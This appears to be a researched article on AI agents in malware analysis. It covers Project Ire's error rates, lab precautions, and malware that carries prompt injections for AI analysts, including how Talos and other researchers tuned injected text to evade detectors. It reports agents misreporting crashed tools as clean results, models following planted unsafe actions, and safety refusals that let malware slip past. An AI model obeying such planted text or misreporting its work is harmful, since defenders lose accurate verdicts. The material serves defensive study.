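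The analyst could give these hints only because they had already solved the sample. With an unfamiliar file, they might have accepted GPT 5.1's first answer.

The second sample was much harder. The analyst had needed about six hours to work out its encryption by hand and write a script that decrypted it and similar files. GPT 5.1 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced a working script in 30 minutes, though only for that sample. The analyst estimated that even with another hour to check and generalize the script, this approach would save a lot of time.

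The agent did worse at writing reports. The analyst tested it on samples the analyst had already reported on, so errors were easy to spot, and had it recheck details such as addresses, hashes and file names against the sample. After five rounds, the reports still often had mistakes in important places, including the indicators of compromise and the relationships between files. Verdicts were the weakest part. The models misjudged which findings mattered, and when they had access to VirusTotal, they mostly repeated the antivirus engines' conclusions. This is a problem because G DATA's analysts specifically receive files that such engines get wrong. Forbidding the models from using VirusTotal for verdicts helped only partly.

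The agent covered large amounts of material better than a person. In an application of about ten thousand files, it found a leftover project name that the analyst had missed during a detailed examination a year earlier.

The difference between the scripts and the reports is probably due to how easily each can be checked. An agent can run a decryption script, see it fail and try again, and an analyst can then run it on the sample to confirm the result. The analyst still has to read the script briefly, since it could print an invented address. A paragraph about what a file is for can't be tested this way. This is one analyst's experience with a few samples, and newer models have since replaced all three that were tried first, so the particular errors may be out of date.

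### What the set-up enforces

If the operator has configured Zeltser's laboratory properly, some precautions hold regardless of what the agent decides. A sample on the Windows machine has no direct route to the internet. A filter limits the agent's connections to listed destinations unless someone disables it. The agent cannot ordinarily reach the analyst's own files unless someone has shared a folder with REMnux. Snapshots can undo any damage to the virtual machines, but someone has to restore them.

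In *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips*, Zeltser (2026) advises analysts to have the agent ask for approval before it runs a sample, uploads files or installs tools. The allowlist helps enforce this for installations. The laboratory doesn't control when a sample is run, so approval for that step depends on the agent following the instruction, unless the agent's software holds the command until a person approves it. Zeltser also suggests a time limit when the agent leads the work, so that it can't spend hours retrying something that fails.

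In some investigations, Zeltser lets the agent plan the work, run the tools and interpret their output, but the analyst always verifies the findings and is responsible for the conclusions. Several of the recommended checks, such as confirming that an address came from the sample and not from a tool's own banner, correspond to errors seen in the G DATA trial. To avoid biasing the agent, analysts should also describe the sample in neutral terms and keep earlier reports out of its reach, because it may adopt the reports' conclusions.

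An agent may report that a tool found nothing when the tool crashed or ran out of time, so the analyst has to check the log. For any claim that a program is malicious, Zeltser asks whether the evidence is a string in the file, code capable of malicious behaviour, or a recording of the sample behaving that way.

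## Microsoft's Project Ire and how reliable its verdicts are

Zeltser leaves the final judgment on a program to the analyst, and in G DATA's trial the verdicts were the weakest part of the models' reports. In August 2025, Microsoft unveiled Project Ire, a prototype agent that gives the verdict without human help (Axios, *Microsoft unveils AI agent that can autonomously detect malware*, 2025). Ire receives a file with no information about its origin or purpose, reverse engineers it and classifies it as malicious or benign.

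Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* explains why the company wanted such an agent. Its Defender security products scan more than a billion devices a month, and experts routinely have to review software by hand. These experts get tired, and their judgments of similar files are hard to compare. Automating the work is difficult because no program can check whether a verdict is right, and many features of malware, such as protection against reverse engineering, also appear in legitimate software.

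### From file to verdict

Ire combines language models with reverse-engineering tools that the models can call. It works through a file in roughly this order:

1. Automated tools identify the file's type, its structure and the parts that deserve a closer look.
2. Two analysis frameworks, angr and Ghidra, reconstruct the program's control flow graph, a map of which pieces of code can run after which. This map guides the rest of the analysis.
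3. The language model examines the program one function at a time. It calls tools such as decompilers and documentation search, and summarises what the important functions do.
4. Ire adds each result to a "chain of evidence", a log that lets a reviewer trace how it reached its conclusion.
5. A validator compares the claims in Ire's report with the chain of evidence. It draws on statements written by malware analysts on the project.
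6. Ire writes the final report and gives its verdict.

Microsoft's 2025 announcement says that Ire "can invoke" the validator but does not say whether every report went through it. Microsoft's later project page, *Project Ire*, describes a built-in check of the final report.

### Whether Ire runs the samples

Most of these steps are static analysis, but Ire's tools also include sandboxes for memory analysis, which build on an earlier Microsoft project called Freta. Such a sandbox normally has to run a program before there is anything in memory to examine, so Ire can probably have samples run. Microsoft doesn't say when or why Ire does this, how long a run lasts, whether the sandbox has outbound network access or how many of the test files were run. At least one published verdict, from June 2026, relied on decompilers alone.

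The sandboxes are described as tools that Ire calls, which suggests that samples run outside the agent's own machine. That would be a sensible design, but outsiders can't confirm it, so they can't compare Ire's containment with the REMnux laboratory's.

### The driver test

Microsoft reports the results of two tests as precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious files that get flagged.

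The first test used Windows drivers, the programs that let the operating system work with hardware. The malicious ones came from a public database of drivers that attackers use to get around security controls, and the benign ones came from Windows Update. Ire classified 90% of the files correctly and flagged 2% of the benign ones. Its precision was 0.98 and its recall was 0.83. These rates imply that slightly more than half of the drivers were malicious, as were about one in six of those Ire did not flag.

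Public files are an easier test if they, or articles about them, were in the language model's training data. To measure how much this can help, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, gave two models eight builds of a public compression program with about 200 changed lines. Both models fully solved every build, for two to three dollars each. On an original compression program of realistic size, GPT-5.5 solved only three of eight builds. Microsoft doesn't say how many of the drivers may have been covered in its models' training data.

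### The files that nothing else could classify

The second test avoided this problem. It used nearly 4,000 files created after the models' training data ended. No other automated tool at Microsoft could classify these files, and they were waiting for expert review. Ire worked on them without help. Its precision was 0.89, its recall was 0.26, and it flagged 4% of the benign files.

Microsoft calls this performance moderate and emphasises the small number of false alarms. It doesn't report what share of the files were malicious, but the three published rates determine it. If that share is $p$, then

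$$0.89 = \frac{0.26\,p}{0.26\,p + 0.04\,(1-p)},$$

which gives $p \approx 0.555$. For every 1,000 files, the results would look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious | 144 | 411 | 555 |
| Benign | 18 | 427 | 445 |
| All files | 162 | 838 | 1,000 |

Of the 838 files that Ire did not flag, 411 (49%) were malicious. The published rates are rounded, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 44% to 54%. A "benign" verdict lowered the chance that a file was malicious only from about 55% to about 49%, so files like these can't be assumed safe because Ire did not flag them. A sandbox run that shows no malicious behavior has the same weakness, because much of the malware passes that test too.

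A flag is much more informative, since it raises the chance that a file is malicious from 55% to 89%. Ire could therefore help experts decide which files to review first. Every other automated tool had failed to settle these files, so catching even a quarter of the malware among them is a gain. The experts would still have to review the other 84% of the queue, and automatically blocking flagged files would block 18 harmless ones for every 1,000 files in the queue.

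The 0.89 precision also depends on the share of files that are malware. Suppose a security-review agent had the same recall and false positive rate but examined 10,000 software packages, of which 100 were malicious. It would catch 26 of those and wrongly flag 396 harmless packages, so only 6% of its warnings would be right. With the better rates from the driver test, 30% would be right. An agent might well make fewer mistakes on ordinary packages than on files selected for being difficult, but precision measured on a queue that is half malware doesn't apply where malware is rare.

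Microsoft also doesn't explain how it established which of the 4,000 files were malicious, though presumably its experts decided. In Help Net Security's *Project Ire*, Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, described several cases in which the agent contradicted a human expert and turned out to be correct. If experts made similar mistakes when labeling the 4,000 files, some of Ire's apparent false alarms may have been real malware.

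### What a chain of evidence can establish

Like a human analyst's report, each of Ire's reports includes the supporting analysis, with an evidence section, summaries of all the functions Ire examined and other technical details. In one published example, Ire examined a rootkit, a type of malware that hides deep in the operating system. The report identifies a function that monitors and can interfere with Windows Explorer, another that contacts web servers and a third that redirects the start of other programs. It also mentions functions whose purpose Ire could not determine. A reviewer can check each description against the named function in the file, which is far quicker than analyzing the file from scratch.

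According to Microsoft, Ire was the first reverse engineer at the company, human or machine, to write a "conviction case" (one strong enough to justify automatic blocking) for a particular sample from an advanced attack group. Defender now blocks that sample.

In the second published report, on a program that shuts down antivirus software, Ire mistook one function for a defence against debuggers. The validator marked the claim as unsupported, and the final report includes a note that the assumption could not be fully validated. The developers later fixed the problem by changing the decompiler's rules. The error therefore began in a tool's output, and a chain of evidence built on that output would have included it. The validator flagged the claim because the experts' statements didn't support it. It would presumably do worse with behaviour that none of the experts had written about.

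Other developers apply stricter rules to unsupported claims. *MEvince* (2026) describes software that identifies attack techniques in written malware reports. It accepts a claim only if the claim cites behaviour that the report describes as observed or, in some cases, an explicit statement of what the malware can do. Without a valid citation, the software abstains and records what evidence is missing. This keeps it from presenting a hypothesis as a finding, but because it reads reports and not programs, it can't detect errors in the reports.

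A match with known malware can also serve as evidence. *AsmRAG* (Karbab, 2026) breaks a program into functions and searches a database for functions that do the same thing, even if the instructions differ. If enough of them resemble malicious code, the system flags the file and shows the analyst the closest match. On about 40,000 programs from 17 malware families and clean Windows machines, it reached an F1-score, which combines precision and recall, of about 96%. An analyst can compare two pieces of code more easily than judge a paragraph about what one of them is for. However, the method needs similar code in the database, and existing tools had not recognised the files in Microsoft's harder test.

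These records can't show that the analysis was complete. If Ire never unpacks the harmful part of a program, or misreads the one function that matters, its chain of evidence for a "benign" verdict may still contain only true statements, and a reviewer could confirm every one and miss the malware. The 411 missed files in the table presumably had records too.

*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 papers and concludes that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents whose authority has limits or whose behaviour can be audited.

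### Calculating the verdict from the claims

A chain of evidence may also omit whatever decided the verdict. *MARS* (Choi, 2026) cites experiments in which language models' explanations left out factors that had influenced their answers. Choi's system, also called MARS, closes this gap by having the model only make claims about the file, which a fixed formula then turns into a verdict.

Each claim has one of eleven categories and a severity from 1 to 5. The category determines a weight $w$, which Choi set by hand, and the severity determines a multiplier $m$ between 0.55 and 1.5. The file's score is the sum over all claims:

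$$S = \sum_{c} w_{\text{category}(c)} \times m(\text{severity}(c)).$$

For example, suppose a model makes three claims about a file. A suspicious request to the operating system has weight 2.2, which is multiplied by 1.25 at severity 4, so it adds 2.75. A web address at severity 3 adds 1.0. A trusted signature at severity 3 is a benign sign and subtracts 1.5, so the score is 2.25. Choi chose a separate threshold for each model using 197 other files. This file would be labeled benign with GLM-5.2's threshold of 3.025, but suspicious with Gemma4-31B's threshold of 2.1. A file is labeled malicious if its score is at least twice the threshold.

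Choi compared this method with simply asking the model for a verdict. The test used six models and 1,195 Windows and Linux programs, about half of them malicious. Each model received the same evidence from static tools for both methods. The direct verdict was more accurate with all six models. The gap was smallest for DeepSeek-V4-Pro (89.8% against 86.1%) and largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash (94.0% against 73.1%). A seventh model, which its provider has since withdrawn, did 16.3 points better with the formula.

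Badly chosen thresholds explain only part of the gap. When Choi used the test answers to pick the best threshold for each model, direct verdicts still beat the formula by 2.2 to 16.1 points in balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on benign and malicious files. Removing certain telltale fields from the evidence also lowered recall more with the formula (29.2 points) than with direct verdicts (10.0 points).

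In return, the formula gives a verdict that anyone can recalculate from the claims. Choi reproduced all 9,456 stored verdicts exactly, including 2,366 from two models that are no longer available. An organisation could also change its scoring rules and apply them to old cases without running a model again. But when Choi compared the formula with the system's own default scoring rules on the same claims, the two agreed on only 49.5% of the labels, which shows how much a MARS verdict depends on the chosen weights and thresholds.

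The claims are still the model's judgments. Choi did not have experts check them, and the optional support check uses the same family of model, so it may repeat the original mistake. The claims can also change when the request is repeated. In a smaller study with three models and ten runs per file, direct verdicts agreed on whether to raise an alert in every run for 70% to 100% of files, depending on the model and platform. The formula's verdicts agreed in every run for 63% to 97% of files.

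MARS can add a recorded run of the program to the evidence. Each sample runs for 60 seconds in a freshly restored virtual machine. If the recording fails, the system marks this evidence as unavailable, so that a missing recording isn't treated as a sign that the program is harmless. Choi tested this on only 20 selected files, with mixed results. With the basic version of the formula, alerts on malicious Windows programs rose from five of seven to all seven, but alerts on malicious Linux programs fell from six of seven to five.

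The high accuracy of the direct verdicts also calls for some caution. Choi trained a simple classifier on each file's processor type, size, randomness, packing and signature, without access to the program's code or text. It reached a balanced accuracy of 93.6% on Windows files, slightly above the models' average of 92.4%, and 88.8% on Linux files, below their average of 90.9%. In this collection, 88% of the 32-bit Windows programs were malicious, compared with 14% of the 64-bit ones, so a model could do well without understanding what any program did. Microsoft's driver test may have a similar flaw, because its malicious and benign files also came from different sources.

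### What has changed since the 2025 tests

On its project page, Microsoft still quotes the driver results, leaves out the harder test and says that Ire "will ship" inside Defender under the name Binary Analyzer. The most detailed newer evidence is Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* (2026), a June post about a single file. LOTUSLITE is a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. When Microsoft picked up this variant in May, only one of 72 security products on VirusTotal flagged it. Ire classified it as malicious in one run and described how it installs itself, communicates and survives a restart. The description matched what the security company Acronis had published about a related sample.

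One function in the file has a name that suggests it controls a network driver, but its code only makes the malware start when the user logs in. Ire flagged the name as suspicious but did not report that the program intercepts network traffic. It also did not attribute the malware to anyone, even though the file contains the name of a known attack group. Microsoft points out that such text could bias a model's verdict.

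The case shows that Ire can recognise malware that most products miss, but it isn't a basis for revising Ire's error rates, because Microsoft's researchers had good reason to expect the file was malicious. They found it by searching for samples that behaved like LOTUSLITE. They also linked it to the LOTUSLITE family themselves, since Ire's report doesn't mention the family.

The underlying models have improved a great deal. In *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack*, Zorz (November 2026) reported that the security company Intezer had used AI to rebuild source code for Slack, Apple's Finder and a backdoor from the Turla group, starting from the finished programs. For a more systematic measurement, Spence and colleagues wrote 19 programs from scratch, averaging about 17,000 lines, and compiled them into 262 versions, many with strong protection against analysis.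 Four of the programs are harmless imitations of malware. For these, the agent has to write a tool that removes the effects of six kinds of malicious behaviour without damaging the user's data.

| Model | Malware score (of 6) | Overall score (of 6) | Versions graded (of 262) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.72 | 5.55 | 181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.06 | 3.69 | 254 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.19 | 2.58 | 223 |
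| Claude Opus 5 | 0.34 | 1.91 | 256 |

The scores cover only runs that the researchers could grade. Almost a third of the runs by the public version of GPT-6 Astra have no grade, mainly because it often refused on safety grounds. An analyst who relied on it would need another way to handle those files. Protection against analysis, which malware authors use heavily, hardly affected GPT-6 Astra, but it cut Claude Fable 5.1's score from 5.33 to 0.32 on otherwise identical builds.

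These results make it likely that an agent like Ire would now miss fewer of the hard files than in 2025, if it uses one of the strongest models. They don't show how many fewer, because the benchmark measures how well an agent understands a program, not whether it can tell malware from legitimate software. It doesn't penalize an agent for calling legitimate files malicious.

With safeguards off and no spending limit, GPT-6 Astra fully solved a version in 88.0% of single attempts, and at least one of four attempts succeeded for 99.2% of versions. But only the researchers' private grader could identify the successful attempts. The model produced both correct and incorrect solutions for 69 versions, and Spence and colleagues did not test any way to choose between them.

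## Malware that carries messages for an AI analyst

Most protection against analysis makes a program harder to understand. Some malware authors now also add text addressed to the AI that may read their files. The text has no effect when the program runs, but they hope it will persuade a language model to call the file harmless or stop analysing it.

Putting messages for an AI analyst in malware is a form of prompt injection. It can work because a language model receives the analyst's question and the file's contents as one body of text. Unless the model keeps them strictly apart, it may follow a sentence from the file as if the analyst had written it. Fetterman (2026) describes this weakness for Talos, Cisco's threat research group, in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*. WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker*, published by the antivirus company ESET, attributes it to the design of today's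 models, which lack a dependable boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content.

### Why reading is not passive for a language model

Analysts regard reading malware as safer than running it because a program that isn't running can't do anything. A comment in the code may mislead a human analyst, but the analyst still knows that the malware's author wrote it. An AI agent chooses each action based on all the text it has received so far, including text from the file, so the file's text can influence whether the agent skips a check, ends the analysis or runs a command.

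The possible damage depends on what the agent can do. A model that only writes summaries might write a false one, while an agent that can run any command on REMnux might launch a sample the analyst only wanted it to read. For that agent, reading a sample before running it is safer only if something outside the model limits what the agent can do next.

Prompt injection resembles the flaws in analysis tools such as ExifTool, since in both cases an attacker's file affects the software that examines it. But a parser flaw makes the tool malfunction, whereas prompt injection can succeed when every tool works correctly. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes the failure as giving correct tool output an unjustified role. For example, a decompiler may accurately report a sentence contained in a file, and the model may then follow it as an instruction.

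Defenders also have fewer ways to respond to these messages than to a malformed file that exploits a parser bug. Developers can fix the bug so that the file no longer works, but a language model has no single faulty line to correct, and the same text may sway it in one run but not in the next. A virtual machine can contain the damage from a parser bug but not from a false verdict, because the analysis is meant to produce a verdict for use outside the machine.

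### Samples found in 2025 and 2026

The earliest known example is FRUITSHELL, a short script from early 2025 that gives an attacker remote control of a computer's command line. According to Fetterman, it opens with a comment that tells AI systems not to bother analysing the file and describes the script as a harmless calculation, though the script contains no such calculation. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment copied word for word into nine other scripts by at least four attackers. Copying a comment takes almost no effort, so its spread isn't evidence that it worked.

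*In the Wild* (2025), from the security company Check Point, describes the first publicly documented case, a Windows program that an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded to VirusTotal in early June 2025. Its author had named it Skynet. The program seemed unfinished and printed the data it collected to the screen instead of sending it to anyone. It ran several conventional checks for virtual machines and also contained English text intended to make an AI model abandon its task and report that it had found no malware.

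The researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both ignored the passage and continued the analysis. Check Point's *AI Evasion*, a shorter account of the case, adds that the model in the company's analysis system flagged the file as malicious and pointed out the attempted injection.

Check Point guessed that the author's motive might have been curiosity or a joke. Eli Smadja, a research manager at the company, called the malware "naive" in a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, but expected attackers' methods to improve. Check Point Research predicted that malware authors would develop ways to evade AI systems that inspect malware, as they had developed hundreds of evasion techniques in response to sandboxes.

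By June 2026, attackers were using such messages in working malware. *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a campaign that placed text about biological and nuclear weapons ahead of the malicious code so that a scanner's model would refuse the whole file on safety grounds before reaching that code. The campaign spread through PyPI, a public library of Python packages. WeLiveSecurity cites another researcher's finding that one message told the model to report the package as clean. In a separate incident, a package for JavaScript developers repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to use up the limit on how much text a model can take in at once.

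Later that month, *macOS.Gaslight*, a report from the security company SentinelOne's research arm, SentinelLABS, described a backdoor for Macs that steals browser data and a copy of the user's password store. SentinelLABS attributes the malware with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. No static engine on VirusTotal detected the file when SentinelLABS wrote the report.

Gaslight has few conventional defences against analysis but contains 38 fake system messages, most of which falsely report technical failures in the AI agent's session. SentinelLABS explains that the messages are meant to make the agent abort the analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue. It reports no test on a model, so its account doesn't show whether they work.

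*Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026), published on 31 August, reports the next case, which ESET found in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had put a fake request for help with a nuclear weapon into a script that downloads further malware. As in the Hades campaign, the purpose was to make an AI analyst refuse. The group has also checked victims' computers for well-known analysis tools, and WeLiveSecurity infers that it expected the target's defences to include an AI system.

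### False verdicts and missing verdicts

FRUITSHELL and Skynet were designed to get a clean verdict, but for Gaslight and the Ukrainian attack, no verdict at all would have been enough. That may be easier to get, because the attacker doesn't have to persuade the model of anything false about the code. The attacker only has to make the file look like a request that developers have trained the model to refuse.

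A model's refusal helps the attacker if the scanner lets through every file it fails to finish analyzing, because the refusal then has the same effect as a clean verdict. If the scanner sends unfinished files to a person instead, the message draws attention to the malware. Choi's MARS system already treats a failed recording as missing evidence, and a scanner could treat a refusal the same way.

A refusal alone doesn't show that a file contains a prompt injection, since some models, such as GPT-6 Astra, often refuse to analyze malware anyway. Sending every refused file to a person may therefore create a long queue.

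### What the found samples can prove

These files show that some attackers expect an AI to read their malware and want to mislead it. They are weaker evidence of how often the messages succeed, because a message that worked perfectly would leave the file marked as clean, and people have little reason to look at such a file again.

They also can't show how common the practice is. Fetterman counts 84 samples in four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. Talos searched specifically for this kind of text and doesn't report how many files lacked it.

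When Talos tested the messages, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. That figure could change a great deal with a different model or a different way of presenting the file. Even so, a technique that requires only one comment and works a third of the time would appeal to an attacker, especially if failed attempts went unnoticed.

Fetterman also argues that defenders can always detect such messages, because they must be in plain text for a model to read them. Talos therefore searches for them as a sign of malware. A laboratory study published in May 2026 suggests that detection is harder than Fetterman's argument implies when the attacker knows about the detector.

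### Filtering the text before the model reads it

Crawford and McClure (2026), in *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested whether software could catch the text before it reached the model. They prepared 20 small programs, each containing text intended to make an agent describe a completely different program. The agent used the Ghidra decompiler and Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The researchers used automatic search to tune the text against Qwen3-8B, and the tuned text deceived the agent on all 20 programs. When the agent used OSS-120B, a larger model they had not tuned the text against, the text deceived it on 13.

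They compared two detectors. One is a filter that looks for a fixed pattern typical of these attacks. The other is a classifier, a small neural network that they trained on tool output from 100 harmless programs and 40 programs with injected text. On examples held back from training, the results were:

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed pattern | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Trained classifier | 0.83 | 1.00 |

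Precision and recall here refer to texts that contain an injection, not to malware. The published rates fit a test set of only 41 texts, five of which contained an injection. The classifier caught all five and raised one false alarm, while the filter caught three and raised none. Five out of five is weak evidence for perfect recall, because a classifier that catches only 55% of such texts would catch all five about one time in twenty ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$).

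The filter missed all 20 programs after the researchers made a small change to the format of the text. The change also weakened the attack, but it still succeeded on 8 programs with Qwen3-8B and 10 with OSS-120B. The classifier continued to flag all 20 when run on the list of readable strings in each file.

It did worse on decompiled code, where it flagged only 15 of the 24 functions that contained injected text. An agent may read injected text in decompiled code even if the text is missing from the list of strings, so a detector that examines only one tool's output can miss it.

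The researchers then tuned the text to deceive both the agent and the classifier. They succeeded for all 20 programs when the classifier examined only the strings, and for 13 of 20 when it examined the decompiled code. A classifier like this could probably catch many copied messages, such as the FRUITSHELL comment, but it can't be the only defence against an attacker who can test against it.

Its main drawback is false alarms. One false alarm in 36 harmless texts is far too little data for a reliable rate. If that rate held, though, a laboratory that scanned 10,000 files, 10 of them with injected text, would get about 280 false alarms along with the 10 correct ones. The study's harmless programs were also simple examples for people learning C. Legitimate software that uses AI models contains its own prompts and would presumably cause more false alarms.

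### Letting the text through but limiting its effect

In a July 2026 study, Santos-Grueiro assumes that some hostile text will reach the model and influence it, and examines ways to prevent that text from triggering an action or counting as proof. The programs in the study are all harmless and come in matched versions that pass the same behavioural tests. One version contains misleading content and another doesn't, so a difference in the model's answers must come from what it saw in the file.

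An exploratory stage used 30 programs, four models and 11,520 requests. Without protection, the models adopted the planted conclusion or action in 38 of 480 relevant cases (7.9%). Firmer instructions, labelled data, removal of suspicious text and a final check together reduced this to 28 cases (5.8%). The final check contributed nothing, since all 28 wrong answers passed it. Task completion also fell slightly, from 86.2% to 84.5%. These results give little support for the idea that combining several general precautions makes an agent much safer.

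The next stage tested individual controls on 20 new programs with GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, for a total of 40 cases. When the program's text appeared alongside the analyst's instructions, the models proposed an unsafe action planted in the file in 35 cases. They never did so for the clean versions. When the same text appeared only as data, separate from the instructions, they still proposed the action in 15 cases.

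Santos-Grueiro then had ordinary software, which follows fixed rules and doesn't interpret the text, approve or refuse each proposal. It checked whether the analyst had allowed that type of action, the details were valid and the action stayed within set limits. It refused all 15 unsafe proposals. When the analyst made the matching request, it approved all 40.

This is the strongest result in the study, because the defence worked even though the text had already influenced the model. But the model completed the task correctly in only 8 of the 40 cases with a legitimate request. The permission check prevents harmful actions but doesn't improve the model's understanding of the program.

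### When several tools repeat one false clue

An attacker can also mislead a model without giving it any instructions. Suppose a program contains a phrase suggesting that it steals passwords, but no code that does so. A tool that lists strings shows the phrase, a decompiler shows it again, and a summary may repeat it. A model would be wrong to count these as three pieces of evidence, because they all come from the same phrase.

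Santos-Grueiro compared two rules for accepting a claim in a report. Both required enough evidence of a suitable kind. One counted every record from every tool separately, while the other used a log of where each record came from and counted each origin once. The rules were applied to the same draft reports, so differences in the models' wording could not affect the comparison. A further stage used 16 more programs and three real analysis tools, Ghidra, r2pipe and angr, with these results:

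| Claims accepted | Every record counts | Each origin counts once |
|---|---:|---:|
| False claims, 20 programs | 23 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| True claims, 20 programs | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| False claims, 16 programs with three tools | 32 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| True claims, 16 programs with three tools | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |

For eight of the programs, the researcher also had the models work with one tool at a time. The counting rule then accepted none of the false claims, but it also accepted fewer true ones overall. It accepted all 16 with Ghidra, 9 of 16 with r2pipe and 5 of 16 with angr, so using fewer tools isn't a good remedy.

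Portland State University advises confirming important verdicts with at least two independent tools. Given these results, the tools should also rely on different evidence, because two tools from different developers don't corroborate each other if both report the same string. To corroborate that a program steals passwords, an analyst would need another kind of evidence, such as password-stealing code that the program can actually reach, or a recording of it reading the password store.

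The rule that counts origins requires the software to record the source of each item from the start, because a later check can't reliably reconstruct it from a written summary. The record also has to be detailed enough to show when items from different places in the file derive from a common source. This happened in half of the 32 cases with three tools, and a simpler rule that matched only identical locations missed all 16. Even with detailed records, the rule would still miss dependencies that nobody recorded.

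The models' drafts also included a free-text answer, which repeated the false claim in all 32 cases even though the rule had rejected it. Santos-Grueiro fixed this by generating the final report only from claims that had passed the check. An agent that writes its own summary after such a check could easily reintroduce rejected claims.

The rule also does not correct ordinary mistakes. With three tools and no planted content, both rules accepted the same false claim in 6 of 32 cases. Across the tests with the 20 programs, the share of answers that were both correct and safe rose from 41% to 48%, so more than half were still incorrect or unsafe.

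### Why the laboratory rates vary so much

The success rates in these studies range from zero to 100%. In one experiment, Santos-Grueiro gave GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 real tool output and let them request a small set of actions. The planted text reached the models in all 32 sessions, but they never proposed the unsafe action. In the earlier test, the same two models had proposed an unsafe action in 35 of 40 cases. The two tests differed in the programs, the presentation of the text and the available actions, and the study doesn't isolate which of these caused the change.

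Neither 35 out of 40 nor zero out of 32 is a general rate for these models, let alone newer ones. Crawford and McClure tuned their text against a small model whose exact set-up they knew, an advantage an attacker may not have against a company's private system. Santos-Grueiro, by contrast, fixed the planted text in advance, but a determined attacker could keep revising it. The programs in both studies were small and harmless, and neither study covers an agent working for hours on a real investigation.

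Comparisons within a study are more reliable. Unsafe proposals fell from 35 to 15 with the same programs and models, and the two rules for accepting claims were also compared using the same programs and models. These results are good reasons to adopt the controls, but a laboratory has to test its own agent to measure the remaining risk.

### Laboratory precautions for the reading step

Fetterman recommends building analysis tools so that text inside a sample is always treated as evidence, never as an instruction. The REMnux tool server already includes an instruction for agents to treat sample text this way. Separating the sample's text from the analyst's instructions takes little effort and is clearly worthwhile, but the 15 remaining unsafe proposals show that labeling the text doesn't guarantee the model will treat it as evidence.

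Labelling text as data also helps little when the text makes a false claim instead of giving an instruction. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) found in *ALIBI* that a cover story inside malware led Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge 30 of 35 malicious files benign, though GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 judged none of them benign.

SentinelLABS advises developers to be prepared to keep hostile content out of the model entirely. That would remove the injection, but also much of the evidence. Analysts usually start from a file's strings, and an agent that never saw them would miss the clues they contain. Withholding only the passages that a detector has flagged probably makes sense, provided that a person looks at them.

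Using one component to read hostile text and a separate one to approve commands matches laboratory practice better. Hostile text can influence the model that reads it, much as malware can tamper with a traffic filter on the machine it infects, so the model shouldn't decide whether its own next command is safe.

The permission check in Santos-Grueiro's study makes an agent less flexible because it excludes free access to the command line. It would reject REMnux's request for running any command. It might also reject the most useful thing the agent did in G DATA's trial, writing and running its own decryption scripts. A laboratory could still allow such scripts in a disposable machine with no network connection, where a bad decision would do less harm. The laboratory would then depend more on the sandbox than on the permission check.

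Using a second AI model as the separate component may not provide much separation. Santos-Grueiro cites an experiment with GPT-4o in which injected text led to code execution in 2% to 4% of attempts against single agents, but in 72% to 80% of attempts against a team of agents that passed work to one another. A summary passed from one agent to another may not show that part of it came from an attacker. This is why the permission check in the July study uses fixed rules.

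A malware sample can also influence an agent's later work through the agent's notes. Restoring a snapshot removes the malware's changes from the virtual machine but leaves any notes the agent saved elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro therefore had the software store the status of each claim with the note, so that a guess was still marked as a guess when the agent read it again. All 16 stored notes kept their status. No model tried to present one as confirmed without new evidence, so the test didn't establish whether the software would have stopped such an attempt.

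## Review agents that decide for themselves what to run

Santos-Grueiro's permission check used fixed rules to decide whether an agent's proposed action could go ahead. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, coding agents that developers also use for security reviews, give much of that job to another AI model. Both agents can run shell commands, which are typed instructions that start programs and change files. An approval classifier is a model that decides whether a proposed command may run without a person's approval.

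An agent that could only read code would be safer but a worse reviewer. OpenAI trained a code reviewer as part of its GPT-5-Codex model and found that the reviewer caught more real problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole repository (the folder that holds a project's files) and run code.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users approved 93% of these requests. It also describes approval fatigue, in which people who get many requests stop reviewing them closely. By August the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

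A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most of the commands are probably harmless. But many users avoid the requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. In June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. OpenAI saw the same habit among its own staff, a sizable minority of whom let Codex run any command that began with the word "python" (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

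### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode, released in March 2026, is a compromise between constant requests and none. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, lists the execution of malicious code among the dangers the classifier checks for. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code settles most proposed actions at the first of these steps that applies:

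1. The user's own rules may allow the action, block it or require a request for approval. Auto mode suspends any "allow" rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run.
2. The agent may read files, and edit most files in the project folder, without review.
3. The classifier judges everything else, including any shell command that does more than read.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, the model reviews the same information again, this time reasoning before it decides.

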